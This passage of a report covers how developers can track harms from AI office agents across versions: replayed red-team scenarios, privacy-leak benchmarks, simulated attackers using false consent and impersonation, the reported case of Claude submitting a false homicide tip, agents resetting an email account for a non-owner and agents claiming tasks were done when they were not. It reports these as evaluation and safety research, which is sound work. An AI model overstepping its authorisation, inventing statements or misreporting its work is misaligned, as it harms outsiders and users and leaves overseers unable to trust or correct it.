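The calculations below illustrate how much a typical campaign can reveal. They assume that scenarios are independent, which is a simplification for a search that learns from earlier ones.

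X-AgentRed found harm in 19 of 250 scenarios with the Claude agent, an HPR of 7.6%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of plausible values for a proportion, is about 4.9% to 11.6%. This range is for how often scenarios produced this way cause harm, and it doesn't account for errors by the judges.

If an update raised the true rate by half, from 7.6% to 11.4%, the developer would need about 930 fresh scenarios for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. That is almost four times as many as Jung and colleagues ran on each agent.

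Replaying the same scenarios is more efficient. Suppose the developer runs the same 250 scenarios on both versions. Twelve that were safe become harmful and three that were harmful become safe, so the number of harmful scenarios rises from 19 to 28. If the update made no difference, each of these 15 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would then be 1,152/32,768, or about 0.035, which is the p-value from an exact paired test.

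If the 19 and 28 cases had come from two separate sets of 250 scenarios, p would be about 0.17, because a fresh set might contain more dangerous scenarios. Replaying the same scenarios removes that source of variation.

A developer who tests many harms separately will also get false alarms. With ten independent tests and no real change, the chance that at least one gives p below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

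### Why one replay is not enough

An unchanged agent can pass a scenario on one run and fail it on the next. Feng and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 four times on each combination of a task and a harness (the program that connects a model to its tools), and 769 combinations were usable. In 574 of them, no run caused harm, in 103 all four did, and in the other 92 some did.

These figures imply that two randomly chosen runs of the same combination would get different verdicts about 6.5% of the time. In a set of 250 scenarios, that is about 16 changes with no update to the assistant, roughly eight in each direction. The total of 15 changes in the illustration is therefore about what chance would produce, and only the 12-to-3 split suggests that the assistant got worse. The paired test allows for independent random flips, but it can't show which of the 12 scenarios have really become more dangerous.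 To find out, the developer would have to run both versions several times on each scenario and compare the share of harmful runs.

Random flips can also make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose ten scenarios each cause harm in 30% of runs. The three that happen to cause harm in March become regression tests. In June the agent has not changed, but on average only about one of the three will cause harm again. It would look as if the developer had fixed most of the problem. The developer can avoid this by rerunning each scenario after selecting it and using only the new runs for the starting score.

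Overall scores vary more between repeated runs on some tests than on others. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) ran the same 50 harmful requests three times on an agent called DrugAgent, and the attacks succeeded 50%, 30% and 26% of the time. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) found a fairly stable overall rate across three runs of its 155 cases, but the number of successful attacks stayed the same in only 16 of its 30 risk categories. A developer may therefore be able to trust a small change in the total more than a change in one kind of harm.

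Research on agents' performance suggests that detecting small differences can require many runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that scores based on a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran each combination of agent and model 52 times on one programming task. With only three runs of each, they would have ranked the weaker of two combinations higher 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that reliably detecting the differences between agents would take about 39 to 113 runs of each.

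Large improvements are much easier to detect. Feng and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Opus 4.8 on 719 combinations of task and harness. In 227 of them, the older model caused harm at least once in four runs and the newer one caused none. The reverse happened in seven. The comparison left out any task if either model had failed a harmless version of it, which makes it less likely that the newer model looked safer only because it couldn't do the work.

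### A fixed test set and a fresh search

A fixed test set makes scores comparable, but it covers a smaller share of what the agent can do as the agent gains tools. Developers also fix the failures the set reveals, so the score can improve while similar failures remain. And if the attacker adapted the scenarios to weaknesses in the March version, replaying them gives the June version an advantage.

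A fresh search can test new tools and look for new weaknesses, but a higher score may then come from a better or luckier search. Huang and colleagues partly solve this by keeping the websites, user tasks, permitted kinds of attack and success checks the same. Within those limits, the attacker can change an attack's wording, placement and timing. The researchers also ran a non-learning attacker on the same tasks, and its success rate averaged 15.2% across eight agents, compared with 20.4% for the learning attacker. A developer could use the non-learning attacker to compare versions of an agent and the learning one to find new harms.

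The safest approach is to run both a fixed set and a fresh search on both versions. Each search should start from scratch, with the same attacker, number of attempts and judge. For the office assistant, the results might look like this:

| Tests | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| 250 scenarios saved from March | 8% | 7% |
| New search in June, run separately on each version | 13% | 14% |

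Most of the increase from 8% in March to 14% in June, which made the assistant look much more dangerous, comes from the change in the search. The June search finds almost as much harm in the March version. The remaining differences of one percentage point are well within what chance could produce.

If the assistant gained its file-sharing tool after March, scenarios that need the tool can't run on the March version, so they belong in a separate count. If the assistant leaks a file in 6 of 50 such scenarios, the developer has found a new harm and can start tracking it, but has no earlier rate for comparison.

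The fixed set will eventually need replacing. When statisticians update the basket of goods in a price index, they can link the old series to the new one by pricing both baskets in the same period. The developer can likewise run the old and new test sets on the same version of the assistant. If the old set gives 7% and the new one 12%, the five-point gap comes from the change of tests, and the developer should compare later scores on the new set with 12%.

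Running both kinds of test on both versions takes 1,000 runs instead of 250, not counting repetitions. A small firm could do fewer runs by keeping a smaller fixed set and running the full comparison only after major changes, but it could then detect only large increases in harm.

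## End-user privacy as a test case

Running the same tests on two versions of an agent only helps with harms that a judge can find in the record of a run. Privacy violations are easier to find there than most downstream harms because they often happen in a single action, when the agent sends a specific detail to someone. A judge can read the message and compare it with what that person should have received.

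### When passing on information is wrong

The IBM developers mostly worried about keeping data from people without permission to see it. In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a broader standard, contextual integrity, under which a flow of information is acceptable if it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger et al., 2026) describes a flow by five features: the subject (the person it is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which the sender passes it on.

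Changing any one of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a physician may receive but a bank's loan officer may not. In the case of the colleague's weekly clinic visits, the terms change. Staff share their calendars so that others can find a free hour, and the manager may look at the appointments for that purpose, but the assistant used them to report on who had been least available.

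An agent can do its job well and still break these norms, because most tasks can succeed whether or not it reveals extra details. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to comment on a proposed code change, using a chat between colleagues. It approved the change as asked, but its comment also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence. In a pilot study by Staab and colleagues, an agent violated privacy in 87 of 240 tasks and still completed 67 of those 87.

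### Connecting the assistant to a customer database

Suppose the firm connects the office assistant to a customer database run by an outside supplier. The assistant can now look up customers' records and add to them. This creates at least four new flows:

| Subject | Information | Sender | Recipient | Acceptable terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Full record, including notes | Supplier | Employee who asked | To handle that customer's order |
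| Customer | Address, phone number and delivery times | Employee, through the assistant | Courier | To make one delivery |
| Customer | Purchase history | Employee, through the assistant | Colleagues in a shared channel | To plan sales, without names |
| Colleague | Remarks in meeting notes | Employee, through the assistant | Supplier | None, since the colleague never agreed |

One customer, Ruth Hale, is waiting for a replacement part. Her record contains her address, phone number, two missed payments, and a note that she can't take deliveries on Monday, Wednesday or Friday mornings because she has dialysis. An employee asks the assistant to book a courier and "send them everything they need, so they don't have to ring us". The courier needs the address, the phone number and the delivery times. An overly thorough assistant might paste in the whole note, including the mention of dialysis.

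*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to make agents leak information in much the same way. Its red-teaming model rewrites ordinary requests using ten patterns that tend to cause leaks, such as asking for a message that makes sense on its own. The rewritten requests must not ask for the protected information or imply that an outside recipient already has access to the source.

To decide whether the assistant overshared, the judge needs four things:

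1. A list of what each recipient should and shouldn't receive. Guo and colleagues put this in a "contract" that the target agent never sees. The tests in *Capable but Careless* (2026) specify both what the agent must share and what it must not. Both lists matter, because an assistant that tells the courier nothing also leaks nothing.
2. The exact text of everything the assistant sent or wrote, including attachments, calendar entries and additions to the database. The judge that Guo and colleagues use has to name the leaked detail, its destination and the step at which it leaked.
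3. The real audience. A whole department may be able to read a calendar entry meant for one person.
4. What the recipient can work out. If the assistant leaves out the dialysis but tells the courier to try the hospital's kidney unit on those mornings, the courier can guess. Staab and colleagues warn that filters struggle with such leaks, because the message may never contain the protected fact.

The tests the developer has to rerun depend on how the connection changes. If the supplier adds transcripts of customers' phone calls, the developer should test them with every channel through which the assistant can send information. Five runs for each of five channels would be 25 runs for one typical request. If the assistant gains access to more records, the developer needs new starting data for the old requests.

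If the supplier starts sharing its records with another company, the assistant may behave as before. In that case, the judge can score the saved runs against a new contract without rerunning the agent. After any change, the developer should also run the same requests with the database disconnected. Any leak that still occurs, perhaps from an old email, doesn't depend on the database.

### Tools that suggest who might be harmed

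Someone still has to think of cases like the customer on dialysis. The IBM study proposes risk scanning, in which a language model suggests possible harms, and this could help.

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023), an early example, builds a grid from a short description of an AI system, with the people it might affect as rows and the ways it might go wrong as columns. The tool turns each cell into a short story, such as one about a qualified job applicant whom the system rejects, and crowd workers and a language model describe the harm that follows. For five systems, 98 crowd workers and GPT-3 described 4,113 harms, which were more diverse than those from either source alone. Nine responsible-AI professionals reviewed the results and found harms they thought they would have missed. But they noted that the tool replaces imagining harms with reviewing them, and there were over 800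 per system on average.

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Farsight*, tested whether such a tool also teaches people to find harms on their own. While people write prompts for a new AI product, Farsight shows them news of related incidents and suggests possible uses of the product, people it could affect and harms it could cause. The researchers had 42 participants list harms without help, then use Farsight, a simpler version of it or a written guide, and then list harms of a similar product without help. Participants listed an average of 2.42 more harms after using Farsight and 3.00 more after using the simpler version, while those who used the written guide listed slightly fewer. The average likelihood and severity of the harms didn't change.

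Privy, a privacy tool that Lee and colleagues tested on 24 practitioners, has developers describe a product's uses and the data they require, then helps them consider 12 types of privacy risk. Half of the practitioners used a version with suggestions from a language model, and the other half used a worksheet with the same steps. Thirteen privacy experts, who did not know which version had produced each report, rated the risks on a six-point scale. They rated those from the model-assisted version higher for relevance (5.09 against 4.06) and severity (5.46 against 4.49). This is good evidence that the suggestions themselves help, although each practitioner described only three risks.

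A developer may also need to repeat a scan even when the product hasn't changed, because new incidents reveal new harms. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) matches products to a collection of 2,034 past incidents and adds new incidents every month. A language model rated its recommendations above those of a simpler method in 86.2% of comparisons. But the system had also learned from a language model's ratings, so the result is weak evidence that it picks the incidents a developer most needs to see.

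### From a suggested harm to a test

All of these evaluations rely on opinions about harms. A red team could find out whether the harms occur in the running product, but "the database may harm customers' privacy" is too vague to test. The prompt for another tool, in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), rejects "Creates bias in the system" and prefers "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality". For a privacy test, the scan would have to supply all five features of a flow. The process might work like this:

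1. The scanning model reads a description of the new database connection and lists the people in the data, including customers' relatives and colleagues named in meeting notes.
2. For each person, it suggests a specific harmful flow, such as the courier learning about Ruth Hale's dialysis from a delivery request.
3. People decide whether the flow would be wrong and write the contract. Some of them should represent customers and staff, because a developer may only ask whether the recipient had permission.
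4. The red-teaming model writes harmless requests and fills the simulated database, and the target agent carries them out.
5. Confirmed leaks join the fixed test set. When the connection changes, the scan starts again from the new description.

Guo and colleagues have already automated most of the fourth step. Their starting cases come from earlier benchmarks and privacy policies, but a scan could instead supply cases from one firm's assistant. None of these studies tested this combination, so nobody knows how many of the suggested harms would be real leaks.

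### How often agents overshare

Guo and colleagues tested 12 agents on 936 tasks in 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In one task, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had to send a hiring manager an update about a job candidate, and it included details from a background check. Some of the overall results are:

| Model and harness | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak in one run | Tasks with a leak in at least one of five runs |
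|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

The researchers kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked, so these figures don't show how often agents leak in ordinary work. The differences between rows are more informative. Claude Opus 5's leak rate was 11 percentage points higher with OpenClaw than with Claude Code, so developers should retest when they change the harness, even if they keep the same model.

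The agents protected obviously sensitive data best. On average, they leaked 17.1% of credit-card details but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. A test that plants only card numbers would therefore make the office assistant look much safer than it is. The agents also leaked information from calendars more often, on average, than from any other source.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues tested older models on 246 web tasks, such as writing posts and filling in contact forms. Five models with the same standard set-up leaked irrelevant personal details in 12% to 46% of tasks. The researchers also asked the models directly whether sharing those details would be acceptable, and concluded that the answers overstate how well agents protect privacy. But the comparison appears to use the agents' task-success scores instead of their privacy scores.

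Using the privacy scores from the main results, the conclusion clearly holds for only two of the five models. GPT-4o gave the private answer 91.5% of the time but protected the details in only 63.8% of tasks, and GPT-4o mini showed a similar gap. GPT-4 Turbo's two scores were almost equal, and the two Llama models protected privacy better in their actions than in their answers. Since a model's answers can make its agent look either safer or less safe than it is, a developer has to run the agent to see how well it protects privacy.

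### Acting without the user's permission

An agent can also go beyond what its user wanted without leaking anything. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that deletes emails when its user only asked which ones could be archived or deleted. They turned 44 real cases into 286 test tasks, each with a list of actions the user had not authorised. Agents took such an action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs.

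Of these failures, 36.6% came from tasks in which the unauthorised action caused no direct safety or privacy harm, so a judge that checked only for harm would have missed them. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led agents to overstep more often (23.5%) than malicious instructions did (17.6%).

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% when they did not. Asking may help less in a real office, because the simulated user always refused unauthorised actions, whereas most people in Anthropic's experiment let a dangerous command through.

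*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on when agents should ask users for approval. Each of 450 participants had an agent that spoke for them in a group chat, using personal information they had provided. Some agents needed approval for every message, some for none, and others only when a second model detected something sensitive. Participants whose agents asked only about sensitive messages felt more in control and were better at spotting leaks than those who had to approve every message.

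That favours selective questions, but the red team then has to test the detector. If the detector doesn't flag Ruth Hale's dialysis, the employee never gets a chance to object. The participants were also guarding their own secrets, whereas an employee may be less careful with a customer's.

Authorisation tests can't replace privacy tests, because they check whether an agent respects the user's wishes, not the wishes of other people, such as the colleague who visits the clinic.

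### Searching for leaks with simulated agents

Some recipients try to get information. Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, simulated three agents: one for the person the data describes, one that holds the data and one that wants it. A language model used earlier runs to rewrite the attacking agent's instructions so that it would obtain more data, then rewrote the defending agent's instructions to prevent this.

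The researchers scored leaks from 0% to 100% according to how much leaked and how quickly. Across five scenarios, the score rose from 3.4% to 76.0% when the attacker learned to falsely claim consent. It fell to 2.5% once the defender checked for consent, rose to 42.2% when the attacker began to impersonate the person concerned, and fell to 7.1% when the defender verified identities. The models behind the agents stayed the same throughout. Developers should therefore retest an agent after editing its instructions, as they would after any other change.

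The impersonation also worked in three of five attempts on an agent in the Atlas browser with a live email account. Five attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that the weakness exists outside the simulation. *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar simulation that also scores whether the defender shares what the recipient needs, so a defender that refuses everything can't get a perfect score.

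### Whose norms the judge applies

Zhang and Yang's judge agreed with people on 98.5% of 200 actions, but it only had to detect whether a listed item had leaked. Deciding what belongs on the list is much harder. When Wang and colleagues had researchers rate the harms that participants listed, the raters' agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

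Guo and colleagues deal with this by leaving out disputed cases. A language model judges each detail from the point of view of a very private person, a pragmatic one and an unconcerned one, and the detail stays in the test only if all three object to sharing it. The model then checks the flow against a privacy policy. This makes the verdicts easier to defend, but it may exclude the clinic visits, since an unconcerned person might not mind sharing them. Because the same model plays all three people, they may all miss the same problems. Six of the seven laws behind the tests are American and the other is European, so a firm elsewhere may need different contracts.

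Staab and colleagues instead list everyone who may know each sensitive fact. The list omits the terms on which those people may use the fact. If a tester based the list on the firm's access rules, the manager would be on it, and the judge would accept the answer about the clinic visits. Others have complained about such shortcuts. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, cites a 2025 position paper by Shvartzshnaider and Duddu whose title describes contextual integrity as "inadequately applied to language models".

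A firm could reduce the problem by asking staff and customers which flows they object to and reporting disputed flows separately from clear violations. It should also date each contract so that nobody mistakes a change in people's opinions for a change in the assistant.

### Small disclosures that add up

Even a low risk of a leak in each task becomes serious over many tasks. Staab and colleagues built 986 sequences with an average of about six tasks each. Without their defence, the agents they tested protected privacy in 68.1% to 89.5% of tasks, but completed only 13.0% to 52.9% of sequences without a violation. Most of this drop occurs because the risk compounds. If an agent has an 89.5% chance of protecting privacy in each task, and the tasks are independent, it has a 0.895^6, or 51%, chance of protecting privacy in all six.

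A judge can catch each of those leaks separately, but a series of acceptable messages that together reveal a secret is much harder to catch. Over several months, the courier might learn several details that each help with a delivery: Ruth Hale is never free on three fixed mornings a week, she can't lift parcels with one arm, and her holiday address has to be near a hospital.

Suppose one customer in 500 is on dialysis, and each of these clues is eight times as common among dialysis patients as among other customers. If the clues are otherwise independent, one raises the probability that she is on dialysis from 0.2% to 1.6%, two raise it to 11% and all three raise it to 51%. A judge who reads only one of the messages would have little reason to object.

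Before the agent sends anything, the defence that Staab and colleagues propose estimates what a recipient could infer. It raised the share of sequences without a detected violation by 22 to 55 percentage points. But each sequence has at most eight tasks, spaced no more than several days apart, so the results don't cover disclosures spread over months. The clues about Ruth Hale might also come from three employees' assistants, none of which has a record of what the others sent.

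Little research has addressed this kind of harm. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) examined 1,322 papers on privacy in AI and found that fewer than 8% focused on leaks by agents, inferences about people or the gathering of scattered details about them.

To track the build-up, the firm would need a log of what all its assistants have told each recipient about each person. A model could then estimate every month what the courier company can infer about Ruth Hale. The log would be sensitive too. The firm would have to build it from real use, because it can't learn from simulated requests which details its employees have actually sent.

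## Harm to outsiders and workers after deployment

A simulated test ends when the agent stops acting, but some harm comes later. Someone outside the firm using the agent may act on a false message it sent, or an employer may decide over several months that it needs fewer secretaries. Developers can track such harms only through records of real use, and the people affected often don't know that an agent was involved.

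### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out as part of an automated test. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model submitted a tip, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), that included the words "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The model had seen nobody, and the page didn't describe the killer.

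Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A false witness statement can waste detectives' time or point them towards an innocent person, even though it doesn't destroy anything.

This tip seems to have done neither. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found it marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that it had never reached them. They did not know about it until Anthropic told them. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*.

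The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 of the 81 days to notice the tip and the other nine to tell the police, so better detection would have helped far more than faster reporting.

Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server or had accessed data that required a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. Police officials also met Anthropic's representatives, as Rosenberg (2026) reports in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*.

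Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches these actions.

These cases came from tests and from Anthropic's own use of Claude, so they don't measure how often customers' agents do such things. But they show that testing on live websites can itself harm outsiders. In a UK AI Security Institute test, another Claude model took actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

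Cutting web access protects outsiders, but the tests then have to run on copies of websites. A copy of the tip page would have shown that the agent invents witness statements, but not whether the real site would treat the tip as spam or, if it didn't, what a detective would have done with it.

### Which records would have revealed the tip sooner

Anthropic's test logs and the police website both had a record of the tip from the first night. Anthropic could have found it the next morning by listing every form the model had sent to an outside site and having a person or another model read them. A program can detect that an agent has submitted a form without judging whether the form is harmful.

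The number of records is a manageable problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The researchers first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for the evaluation group METR, they found transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, dating from January.

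Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found no further incidents as serious as the first four. A simple filter can therefore cut the number of transcripts to review about fiftyfold, but reviewers also have to choose the right records to search and the right question to ask. Anthropic published this result on 9 September, 19 days before it found the false tip. The two findings don't conflict, because Anthropic considers the tip much less serious than the break-ins.

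The police were less likely to recognise that the tip came from a model, because the model had posed as a witness. If agents attached the developer's name and a contact address to every form they sent, an outsider could report a suspicious form to the developer on the day it arrived. Such labels would help only with agents whose developers cooperate, but those developers are also the most likely to act on a report.

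A useful log for the office assistant would record every action that changes something outside the firm. Each entry would include the recipient, the content, the tool used, whether an employee approved the action, and a hash of the assistant's configuration. A reviewer could read all messages to new recipients and a sample of the rest.

The firm should also record what happens after the assistant sends an email. If employees start sending more corrections and apologies, something has probably gone wrong, and no simulation could provide that signal. The configuration hashes would show whether the increase began with a particular update.

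### When several people use the same agent

The police were outsiders because they had no connection to the test. A person can also be an outsider to a conversation with their own agent if someone else is giving the instructions.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied such situations in *Agents of Chaos* in February 2026. They set up six agents on separate virtual machines and gave them lasting memory, email accounts, a shared chat service and a command line that let them run almost any program. The agents could rewrite their own instructions. Each had an owner who configured it and controlled its permissions, but other people could also talk to it. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. The paper presents 11 case studies.

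In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep a made-up password secret. The agent agreed, but later revealed that it was keeping a secret, so the researcher asked it to delete the relevant email. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, and after more pressure it suggested resetting its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. The researcher approved this, then confirmed it when the agent checked. The agent then lost access to its email and did not properly verify that the secret was gone.

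The account's owner suffered the loss but took no part in approving the reset. This failure appears only when the person who gives permission has no right to give it, so a simulation with a single user would miss it. In that simulation, the user who approved the reset would also own the account, and a judge would probably praise the agent for asking twice.

Other failures also required more than one person or agent. Agents obeyed people who didn't own them, disclosed sensitive information and accepted false identities. They passed unsafe practices on to one another and shared libellous claims. In several cases, they reported finishing a task when the files or accounts showed they had not.

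Some trouble came from ordinary instructions. When an owner told an agent to check its email and reply where appropriate, it kept answering messages it had already answered. The owner spent several days refining the instruction. The agent would have passed a test that ended after the first round of replies, even though people kept receiving duplicates afterward.

Shapira and colleagues didn't try to estimate how often such failures happen. They also ignored the agent software's security advice against letting untrusted people talk directly to an agent, so a careful firm should see fewer failures than they did.

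A study like this is good at finding harms, because 20 people will try things that no test designer thought of, but it is much less useful for tracking those harms. The same people can't improvise in the same way on the next version, and the agents changed even during this study, when an update on 10 February repaired their scheduled tasks. A developer could instead turn each case into a simulation with several roles and rerun it after every update.

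### Simulating other people without measuring harm to them

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) shows that a simulation can include other people's conflicting instructions. Its test, BACKDROP, runs each of 618 tasks in a simulated world of nine apps, first in a clean version and then in versions with up to four everyday hazards, such as a message from an acquaintance asking the agent to change something the user had specified. Across 16 models, the average success rate fell from 69.5% in the clean version to 31.3% with all the hazards present. The share of runs in which an agent exaggerated its success rose from 27.4% to 61.4%.

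The "hidden cost" in the paper's title falls mainly on the user. Lia and Dipta calculate it from tasks an agent completes in the clean version but fails when a hazard is present. Two of their additional measures come closer to harm to others. One flags irreversible effects outside the task, and the other flags attempts to change something in an app that the task didn't require.

Neither measure records who was affected. An unwanted change could be a stray entry in the user's own notes or a payment request to a friend. The grader also never flags an agent for reading an app, so an assistant could look through a colleague's appointments without penalty.

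BACKDROP could measure harm to others with a fairly small addition. Its grader already inspects the databases at the end of each run, so it could also count unwanted changes to other people's records. The clean version would then show how many of those changes happen even without a hazard.

### Why a single run can't show a lost job

A simulated friend can receive an unwanted payment request within a single run. A lost job is different, because displacement is a comparison between two situations:

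jobs displaced = jobs there would have been without the agent − jobs there are with it

Nobody can observe the first number. Economists estimate it from similar workplaces that didn't adopt the technology. Suppose the office assistant's maker has 40 clients, and a group of similar firms doesn't use the assistant:

| Firms | Secretaries in January | Secretaries in December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
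| 40 clients with the assistant | 200 | 180 | −20 |
| Similar firms without it | 200 | 188 | −12 |

Firms that bought the assistant lost 20 jobs, while the other firms lost 12 over the same year, perhaps because business was slow. The best estimate is therefore that the assistant eliminated eight jobs. That estimate holds only if both groups would have lost the same number of jobs without the assistant. Firms already planning to cut staff may have been more likely to buy it, in which case eight is too high.

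None of these numbers appears in the record of a run. A red team could ask a language model to play an employer deciding whether to dismiss a secretary, but the answer would be the model's guess about employers, not a measurement of what the assistant did.

### What the employment studies of 2026 found

National evidence on whether AI has reduced young people's employment is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to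 AI, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026).

These results are easier to reconcile than they look, because an employment gap between two groups of workers can open without any overall loss of jobs. Suppose exposed and unexposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and five move from the first group to the second. The exposed occupations now employ 95 and the unexposed 105, a gap of almost 10%, although nobody is out of work. The French result is also consistent with firms keeping their existing staff but hiring fewer beginners.

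The Canadian result is a reason not to blame AI for the whole decline in youth hiring. If hiring falls even in jobs where AI can do little of the work, something else must explain at least part of the decline. AI could still have made the decline worse in jobs where it can do more of the work.

All three studies examine kinds of work rather than particular products, so the maker of an office assistant can't use them to tell what its own product has done. But they do suggest that a developer who counted only dismissals would miss beginners whom clients never hired.

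### What a developer could record about jobs

A developer could ask clients for permission to collect a few figures, beginning before the agent arrives:

| Record | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent completes, and who used to do them | Which work is moving from people to the agent | A person may fill the freed time with other work |
| Number of staff and hours worked in each role | Whether the role is shrinking | A client may be cutting staff for other reasons |
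| Vacancies, new hires and unfilled posts | Whether beginners are losing opportunities | Small firms rarely hire, so changes take years to show |
| Sales, reorganisations and other new software | Other explanations for a change | Clients may not want to share them |

The task records would change first. Suppose an update raises the share of a firm's meetings that the assistant arranges without a secretary's help from 40% to 70%. The developer could detect this within weeks and link it to the new version. The increase would be an early warning of pressure on secretaries' jobs, but not evidence of displacement. If the assistant saves each of three secretaries 30% of their time, the savings add up to nearly one full-time job. The firm might dismiss someone, leave the next vacancy unfilled or give all three more interesting work.

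The most convincing staffing figures would come from a staggered release. The developer could give the assistant to a randomly chosen half of its new clients in January and to the rest in July, and compare staffing in the two groups until July. Few companies would delay a sale for this, and six months is a short time for staffing to change. With only 20 firms in each group, one large reorganisation could also distort the result.

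Asking clients for consent to share their figures introduces its own bias. Suppose 10 of 40 clients cut secretarial jobs. If five of those 10 refuse and the other 35 clients agree, the developer will find cuts at 5 of 35 firms, or 14%, when the true share is 25%.

Some losses would never appear in any client's figures. A client might cancel its contract with a typing agency, which then dismisses two people. Another might take business from a rival by answering enquiries much faster. If clients use several AI products, nobody can tell which one replaced a given hour of work. The developer could still report that secretarial hours fell faster at its clients than elsewhere, which a red team could not find out.

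The records also need limits to protect workers' privacy. At a firm with one secretary, a count of secretaries describes an identifiable person, and a detailed log of who does which tasks could be used to monitor staff. The developer would do better to collect totals for groups of clients, and to ask workers as well as managers what has changed.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Few developers will collect such records voluntarily, since the results might embarrass their customers. A legal duty would give them a reason to do so, and the IBM developers considered regulation when they ranked risks.

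Three relevant provisions of the EU's AI Act (2024) apply to high-risk systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and AI for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, managing workers and law enforcement. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name.

The provider must run a post-market monitoring programme that collects and analyses data on the system's performance throughout its life and checks that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems. Organisations that use a high-risk system, which the Act calls deployers, must also monitor it and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months of logs would have been enough to find the Philadelphia tip, but may not be enough to explain a fall in staffing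 over two years.

The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that lead to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, and it is shorter for deaths and for the most widespread or disruptive cases. A deadline like this wouldn't have shortened the delay in Philadelphia, because Anthropic told the police within 15 days of finding the tip.

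The last of the three provisions covers substantial modifications. These are changes after release that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment, and that either affect the system's compliance with the Act or alter its intended purpose. A system modified in this way needs a new assessment, and a company that modifies someone else's system in this way takes on the provider's duties. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

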